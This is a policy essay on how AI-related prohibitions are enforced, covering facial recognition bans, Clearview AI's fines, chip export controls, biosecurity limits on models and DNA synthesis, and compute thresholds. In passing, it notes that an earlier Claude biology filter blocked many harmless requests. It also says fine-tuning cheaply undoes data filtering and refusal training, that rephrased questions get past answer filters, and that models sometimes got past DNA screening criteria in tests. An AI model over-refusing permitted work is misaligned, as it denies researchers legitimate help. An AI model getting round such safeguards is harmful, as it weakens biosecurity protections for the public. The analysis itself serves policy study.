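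Five or six known searches in about five years is very few for a city the size of San Francisco. The ban may have stopped nearly all searches, or officers may have kept most of them out of the records. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, believes the second explanation: "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

It is even less clear whether the bans affected crime or prevented wrongful arrests. Researchers could compare cities with and without bans, but the comparison is less reliable when officers in a city with a ban can use a neighboring city's system. Wrongful arrests are also hard to count, because a suspect may never learn that a face search led police to them.

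New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, and Virginia largely barred local police from using it in 2021, but both relaxed their rules in 2022. New Orleans began to let officers request searches when investigating violent crimes, which is closer to licensing than to a ban.

### Clearview in Europe

Clearview sells searches of its face database, mainly to police. It claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. Several European regulators have found that it violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and ordered it to stop and to delete Europeans' data.

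Greece fined Clearview €20 million in July 2022, and France fined it the same amount that October. The French regulator gave Clearview two months to show that it had complied, received no proof, and added €5.2 million in April 2023 (European Data Protection Board's *Facial recognition*). In September 2024, the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more if it didn't stop (Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*). With Italy's fine, the total came to roughly €100 million.

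By April 2025, Clearview had paid none of it. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists, explains why. The company appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American authorities to collect a European regulator's fine. Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the notice, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Greek officials had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value, and one told Solomon that "we don't expect to get the payment."

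Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no premises or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive also argued that it can't delete French residents' data because it can't tell a person's citizenship from a photo. The company didn't appeal against the EU decisions and has ignored them.

Regulators could easily detect the violations because Clearview's business consists of doing what they had forbidden. The deterrence condition still failed, because a fine that nobody can collect adds nothing to the expected penalty. The EU's newer ban on face scraping has higher maximum fines but the same weakness against a company that stays out of the EU.

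European authorities have therefore looked for people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and it began investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). If Austrian prosecutors take up the case and win a conviction, executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

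Britain is the exception because Clearview has fought in court there. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from October 19 to 21, 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

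The judges have to decide how far British privacy law covers a foreign company that handles British people's data, including for foreign police and security services. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour, one of the activities that would bring it under the law. It also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, the order matters far more than the fine. Even if the regulator wins, it will still have to make an American company obey, which no EU regulator has managed.

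### Clearview in the United States

Clearview has behaved differently in the United States, where the ACLU sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data. In May 2022 the two sides agreed to a court order. According to the ACLU's page on the case, the order permanently bars Clearview from offering its face database to most businesses and other private entities nationwide. Companies such as Walmart and Bank of America had previously used Clearview.

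The company seems to have complied. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re: Clearview AI*, a federal appeals court opinion, that Clearview's customers have included only government agencies and their contractors since that settlement at the latest. When other states passed privacy laws, Clearview let their residents opt out or stopped doing business there. Unlike a Greek official, an American judge can seize the company's bank account or jail its managers for contempt. Obeying also cost Clearview fairly little, because the order let it keep selling to the police, its main customers.

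Liability has been less successful. On July 13, 2026, Hamilton's court threw out the roughly $50 million settlement between Clearview and people whose faces it had collected. Their lawyers had accepted a claim worth 23% of the company because the mediator said Clearview couldn't "pay any judgment in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions". The lawyers estimated that Clearview was worth $225 million in January 2024, which would make the claim worth about $52 million. The money would have come from a sale or stock market listing of Clearview, from selling the claim to an investor, or from 17% of the company's revenue over a limited period.

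Clearview is a good example of a judgment-proof company. The Illinois law allows $1,000 in damages for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Even if Clearview could have turned its entire $225 million value into cash, it could have paid $1,000 each to only 225,000 of Illinois's more than 12 million residents.

The settlement also gave the victims a financial interest in the company's growth. Two of them objected that their compensation would depend on Clearview continuing and expanding the invasion of privacy they had sued over. The court rejected the deal because of how the lawyers had divided the money, not because of this objection. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, each resident of three other states five, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. The case now returns to the lower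 court, and any new settlement will have to be reached with the same small company.

### AI chips for China

American controls on chip exports have always legally been licensing rules, though they are often called a ban. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to China must apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For several years BIS was expected to refuse nearly all applications for the best chips, so the rule worked much like a ban.

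In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the American chip designer Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The plan replaced the ban with a licence and a charge.

A licence requires officials to know who the buyer is. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant. The firm's owners had links to a fund already on the department's trade blacklist. One approval doesn't show how often the department makes mistakes, but a simple check could have caught this one.

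The 25% charge can't screen out the buyers Washington worries about most for BIS. It might put off a university laboratory with a small budget, but a military contractor or a leading AI company would probably pay it. The charge does have one advantage, since a legal H200 at a 25% premium may be cheaper than a smuggled one. But a blacklisted buyer can't get a licence at any price and will still need a smuggler.

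Chinese developers can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a rule meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026)). The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Many legitimate data centres in those countries will also have to wait for approval.

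### How many chips are smuggled?

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More than a year later, the scale of the smuggling was still unknown, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

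This makes it impossible to say how likely a smuggler is to be caught. In one recent case, prosecutors allege that a defendant diverted more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China, an offence that can carry up to 20 years in prison (Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*). If a chip sells for $30,000, the low end of the think tank's range implies that smugglers moved $300 million of chips in all of 2024, about as much as in this one case. The middle estimate implies $4.2 billion, and the case would be about 7% of that.

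Federal prosecutors have brought four cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork hid where hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips were going, according to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. Dennis adds that BIS has little money for enforcement, and the November rule gives it five more countries to watch. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on chip purchases by universities that US rules were supposed to cut off.

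US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). On November 17, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips, or had "deliberately blinded itself" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

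The controls have had some effect on legal trade. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers had 41%. Some of that fall may reflect the Chinese government's preference for domestic suppliers. Good Chinese chips reduce the profit from smuggling American ones, but they also give Chinese developers the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny them.

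### How often do bans say who will detect a breach?

Many AI prohibitions also exist outside the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues rules relevant to general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other places, from Kenya to South Korea, that have no developer of the most advanced models. It identifies 127 prohibitions and sorts them by target.

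| What the prohibition targets | Definition | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "a specific application or deployment context regardless of capability" | 90 |
| Capability | "what a system can do regardless of use" | 24 |
| Outcome | "a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent" | 13 |

Prohibitions target what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, and about half name a way to detect breaches. Only a fifth of the capability-based prohibitions are binding, and two fifths name a way to detect breaches. This pattern is awkward because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

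Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to specify how breaches will be detected. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detection, often because they appear in criminal statutes that leave discovery to complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters that rely on bad publicity. Conditional bans more often belong to a system of regulation that already has supervisors. Across all 127 prohibitions, 56% specify no means of detection. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, identify an outside monitor.

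The 127 texts include draft bills and voluntary guidance, so not all of them are laws in force, and the study leaves out military and national security rules. It also records each text's provisions on detection, not whether anyone carries them out. Even detection may not stop a violation, since European supervisors detected Clearview's breach and still couldn't end it.

### Why were some of these rules obeyed?

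| Rule | Can the authority reach the offender? | What breaches have cost | Was it obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bans on police facial recognition | Yes | Nothing from the city in San Francisco, as of 2024 | Partly, with an unknown number of hidden searches |
| EU orders to Clearview | No | About €100 million in fines, none of it paid by April 2025 | Apparently not |
| US court order limiting Clearview's customers | Yes | No breach known | Apparently yes |
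| Chip controls on Nvidia's direct sales | Yes | No penalty known | Largely, though officials reportedly found weak checks |
| Chip controls on resellers and shell companies | Sometimes | Criminal charges for a few | Often not |

The rules that held were backed by an authority that could reach the offender, and the offender had something to lose. San Francisco had such an authority but seems not to have used it. How much the offender must give up to comply also matters. Clearview could give up its private customers and survive, but it says that deleting the data might put it out of business. Clarity doesn't explain why some rules held and others didn't, because the EU orders to Clearview were as clear as the American one, and a reseller who forges a customs form knows the law.

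Licensing might have worked better than a ban on police use of facial recognition. Officers who can get approval for a search in a murder case have less reason to quietly ask a neighbouring force to run it, and each application leaves a record that a defence lawyer can request. But police would also run more searches, and some would lead to the wrong person. People who object to the technology itself will prefer a ban, even one that police sometimes evade. Liability seems weaker than either, because a man wrongly arrested after a face search can't sue over the search until he finds out about it.

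A licensing requirement would have failed against Clearview in Europe for the same reason the ban did, since a company that ignores regulators' letters won't apply for permission. Damages might work slightly better than fines, because American states generally refuse to enforce foreign fines but many will enforce a foreign court's award of compensation. However, Clearview would argue that the European court had no authority over it, and the company has little money to pay damages.

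For chips, ordinary liability has no obvious plaintiff, because the harm is to national security and nobody can say how much a given shipment causes. But the government could borrow from strict liability and fine Nvidia a fixed amount for every restricted chip found in China without a licence. If investigators found one smuggled chip in ten and the fine were $300,000, each smuggled chip would cost Nvidia an expected $30,000, about the chip's assumed price. Nvidia can pay, and it is better placed than BIS to refuse a suspicious reseller. It would probably refuse some honest resellers too, and investigators would still have to find the chips, many in buildings they can't enter.

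## Which biological capabilities of AI can be banned?

Nobody has a lawful use for a biological weapon, whereas most buyers of AI chips want them for lawful work. A ban on biological weapons therefore gives up no benefits, unlike the ban on releases in the earlier example, which lost all the benefits careful developers offered. An engineered disease could also kill millions of people, and nobody could recall it once it had spread. Liability doesn't deter the attackers, who may expect to die or may work for a government that won't pay damages. A charge fails too, because the people who would pay most for a weapon intend to use it.

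Biological capabilities are hard to ban because most of the work leading up to a weapon is also ordinary medical research. A scientist designing a vaccine and one planning an attack may read the same papers and ask an AI model the same questions. A ban could cover the weapon itself, orders for synthetic DNA, what a model can do or will answer, or its training data. The further the banned step is from the weapon, the more good research the ban generally blocks.

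Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that AI may add to the danger in two ways. General-purpose chatbots may let more people do what only specialists could do before. Biological design tools, specialised models that work with proteins or genes, may extend what specialists can do. One rule is unlikely to suit both. For instance, a limit on training compute does little to restrict design tools because they are small, as *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out.

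### The weapon itself

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and nearly every country belongs to it. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies however the germ or toxin was made, so it already covers one that an AI model designed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) groups this ban with those on chemical weapons and landmines, which all treat a risk as intolerable rather than as something to manage.

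The Biological Weapons Convention blocks hardly any useful research because its ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a breach from lawful work, and the Convention has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action.

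The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

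The ban probably works better against individuals than against states, because members must enforce it at home and an American court can imprison an offender for life. That matters more as the number of people with the relevant skills grows. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, warn that capabilities once limited to state programmes are spreading to new actors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, doubts that controls on materials or knowledge will stop governments with plenty of money and a civilian biology industry, and it looks instead for ways to make biological weapons less attractive to them.

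The United States has also set limits on research one step short of a weapon. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". His examples include dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A ban of this kind gives up some knowledge, but its supporters think that knowledge isn't worth the risk of an accident or theft.

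### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

A ban on certain training data could be a bright-line rule. Legislators would list the data, and an inspector with access to a developer's files could check whether they contained any of it. Some developers already exclude such data voluntarily. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

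*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works to exclude viral proteins from training data. It compared versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good on everything else. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. On one test, predicting the effects of mutations, scaling up improved the filtered model only 36% as much as the unfiltered one on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

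Two findings weaken the case for relying on data exclusion. Most of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, and several other virus families showed little or no loss. Further training on the missing data also restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing a similar filter on a general language model would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Data exclusion is a weak safeguard, but it is the toughest yet found for models with public weights, because training a model to refuse questions is even easier to undo.

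A different problem appeared in cybersecurity, where removing dangerous material from a model's training offset only a small part of the gain from general progress. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later published. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The effect was presumably small because somebody who understands software very well can work out how to attack it. A general-purpose model might similarly infer a good deal about pathogens from ordinary biology, although the protein experiments suggest that narrow models depend more on having seen the data.

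How much the filter hinders research depends on what it removes. A model trained without viral proteins is less useful to people who design vaccines or use harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy. Evo 2's narrower filter keeps the viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors are testing as an alternative to antibiotics.

Some biosecurity researchers would restrict the data as well as the models. Under tiered access, most biological data would stay open, while the most sensitive new measurements of dangerous pathogens would go only to vetted scientists. Funders and database operators would enforce the restrictions. The NIH already restricts some human genetic data this way to protect patients' privacy. Tiered access would make filtering more durable, since the $80 repair works only for someone who has the missing data. But many viral sequences have been public for years, so a new tier could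 protect only the data that laboratories produce from now on.

A tiered system could also be dangerous in an outbreak if it delayed urgent research. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. A tiered system would need an exception for such emergencies and someone available to authorize it, even on a weekend.

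### What a model can do

There would be little reason to restrict AI because of amateurs if it gave them no real help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps, using 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet but no chatbots, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety filters.

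Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement in success, but the range included no effect.

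The models in that trial are now more than a year old. The evidence on newer ones comes largely from planning exercises, which don't test the manual skill that most of the novices lacked. Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to create a new kind.

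Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be sure. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Anthropic has so far concluded that its models do not reach CB-2, but it called this judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The later Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable. It still produced few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

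Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 had a defensive goal. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were not, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. This suggests the model closed much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, at least in planning.

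In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, the model that followed in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September, was 8.4 days. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, but he asks what score would have counted as reaching it, and he isn't convinced that these methods would detect a sudden jump in advance.

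His question is also the main obstacle to a legal ban on the capability. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts how much Mythos 5.1 could help an attacker, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third scored it zero on a scale of zero to four. If a regulator used the same method, its experts might disagree about whether a model was legal. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgement relies on tests involving many people, which would be slow for an authority to repeat. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its recent changes. This may help explain why, in the survey of twenty jurisdictions, only a fifth of the bans on capabilities were binding.

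### What a model will answer

A rule about answers is easier to write. A regulator could send a model a confidential set of questions and count how many it answers, as Chinese officials do with political topics. But as with image generators, a model can refuse every question on the list and still answer a rephrased version of one.

A filter on answers also stops legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the old filter had stopped too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The new filter still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic's new filter is about right, most of the requests the old one blocked were safe to answer. If a law passed in June had required the old filter, it might not have been amended by August.

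Organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use the less restricted Mythos to get the blocked answers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A government could take over or supervise this private licensing. Harvard's Belfer Center has recommended that the American government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on the most advanced models.

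Vetting is least reliable against the people who could do the most with the model. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Leong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that they included state-backed research groups. A laboratory job proves that someone has skills but doesn't reveal what they intend. However, Anthropic was able to find these users and cut them off because the model ran on its own servers.

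The choice between banning a capability for everyone and allowing vetted access depends on whether the benefits to vetted users outweigh the added risk of an attack. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 10,000 scientists would each gain $20,000 a year from a model that answers everything, for a total of $200 million, and that an attack would cost $1 trillion. A ban would be better only if the yearly chance of an attack were more than 0.02 percentage points (1 in 5,000) higher under vetted access. Nobody can estimate the difference that precisely. The scientists' work may also prevent deaths from natural diseases, which would strengthen the case against a ban.

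Given that uncertainty, how a model is released seems a better basis for deciding on a ban than the odds of harm. Vetting users is a reasonable alternative to a ban if the model stays on the company's servers. Vetting can't work once the company has published the weights, so the case for banning publication is much stronger. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model, which the developer can then remove from the public version and keep for trusted users. Developers may eventually be able to produce both versions from one training run.

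### Orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer does nothing until somebody turns it into physical genetic material, which laboratories often buy from specialist suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step as the key chokepoint. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening is closer to licensing than to a ban, because a laboratory with a good reason can still buy a sensitive sequence. For most researchers, it means some paperwork and perhaps a delay.

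Many suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since the late 2000s. Laws are only now starting to require screening, and they vary considerably by jurisdiction.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Policy of November 5, 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Guidance since October 2024 |
| Who must comply | Anyone with federal life sciences funding, who may buy only from approved suppliers | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
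| Who enforces it | Federal agencies | Member states, through audits | Nobody |
| Largest penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years without any more | 5% of yearly worldwide revenue | None |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to declare that they screened orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test suppliers' screening, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This gives the university a strong reason to watch its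 staff, which it would not have if only the researcher were fined.

The rule binds only people who take federal money, which leaves an obvious gap. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and somebody planning an attack is even less likely to hold a federal grant. The policy will stop that person only if suppliers screen all their customers. Some probably will, because running two systems is a nuisance, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

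Many DNA suppliers want a law that requires screening, because those that screen orders lose sales to those that don't. An open letter in June 2026 asked Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Its signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and include audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

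Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the new policy but see limits to it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects the policy to make misuse harder but thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy covers only new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, and not those already in use. NIST also has a lot to do in under a year and may not get the money for it.

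AI may weaken the screening too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a system based on lists of known sequences could become obsolete as AI tools make it easier to generate sequences that evade it. In Anthropic's tests, its models sometimes got past certain screening criteria, but not reliably.

Screening coverage is much thinner abroad. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins argue that an American law covering the whole market would also affect foreign suppliers, who would have to screen to keep their American customers, because those customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about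 half of global orders.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who tried three suppliers at random would still have about a 63% chance of finding one that let the order through. The new American policy requires screeners to report flagged orders to the authorities. Reporting can lower the buyer's chance of success, because the FBI may intervene after the first refusal, before the buyer can try another supplier. Monrad and colleagues also want to prevent attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, which is harder when the government publishes a list of the good ones.

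### Whom could liability reach?

After an attack, the victims could sue a DNA supplier that hadn't checked its customer, or a developer whose model had given the attacker crucial help. Unlike most attackers, these companies can be found and have assets. A supplier's records might show what it sold and to whom. The case against a developer would be harder, because the victims would have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model, and the attacker might have found the same information in a library.

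Neither company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so both would be judgment-proof and would spend too little on preventing one. But screening costs little compared with the assets a supplier could lose, so the threat of losing them could still persuade it to screen.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* suggests protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit their models to independent biological testing and fix the problems that testers find. This could persuade reluctant companies to accept outside testers, but a developer that passed would have less reason to look for dangers the testers missed. A partial reduction in damages would be safer than full protection because nobody is sure what the tests miss.

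Fines for near misses look more promising here than they did for AI developers in general, because a regulator can create the near misses itself. Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers as an attacker might. If Congress made screening compulsory, the government could immediately fine a supplier that filled a dangerous test order, before anyone was harmed and while the supplier was still in business and able to pay.

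## What can a limit on training compute do?

A regulator can't test an AI model before somebody has trained it, so to act earlier it needs something it can measure in advance. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The thresholds in European and American law determine which developers must report, test or publish, but don't ban the models above them.

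### Counting the operations

For most language models, one line of arithmetic gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

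Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

A training run of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. The developer can calculate this total before it starts, so it knows which laws will apply. A run of this size is hard to hide. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 104 days, which would cost about $50 million at $2 an hour per chip.

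### What the thresholds trigger

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table compares them with the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
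| When the duties apply | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What developers above it must do | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents | The same as in California, with 72 hours to report most incidents |
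| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments | The same as in California, plus registering and paying a share of the regulator's costs |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, through a delegated act | The legislature | The legislature |

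The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can apply the systemic-risk duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but only after finding a problem with it. The developer in the example would have to notify the Commission and test its model, but would have no duties under the two American laws.

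The same model could reach the American threshold through further training. California counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations of later training would be enough.

New York's law comes closest to a licence. As amended this year by the New York State Legislature, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act doesn't let the regulator refuse it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold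 for a large developer. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration is already open and the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law.

New York can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. If a company has promised not to release models above some level of risk, the law makes that promise enforceable, but it does little to constrain a company that promised little. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 went further and forbade large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban. It also cut the largest fines to a tenth of their former level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

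The fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model past 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report, but the attorney general couldn't use the Act's main penalty clause if the start-up refused. The argument about judgment-proof companies supports the opposite approach, since small companies already have the least to fear from lawsuits.

Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Compulsory testing is rarer. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop.

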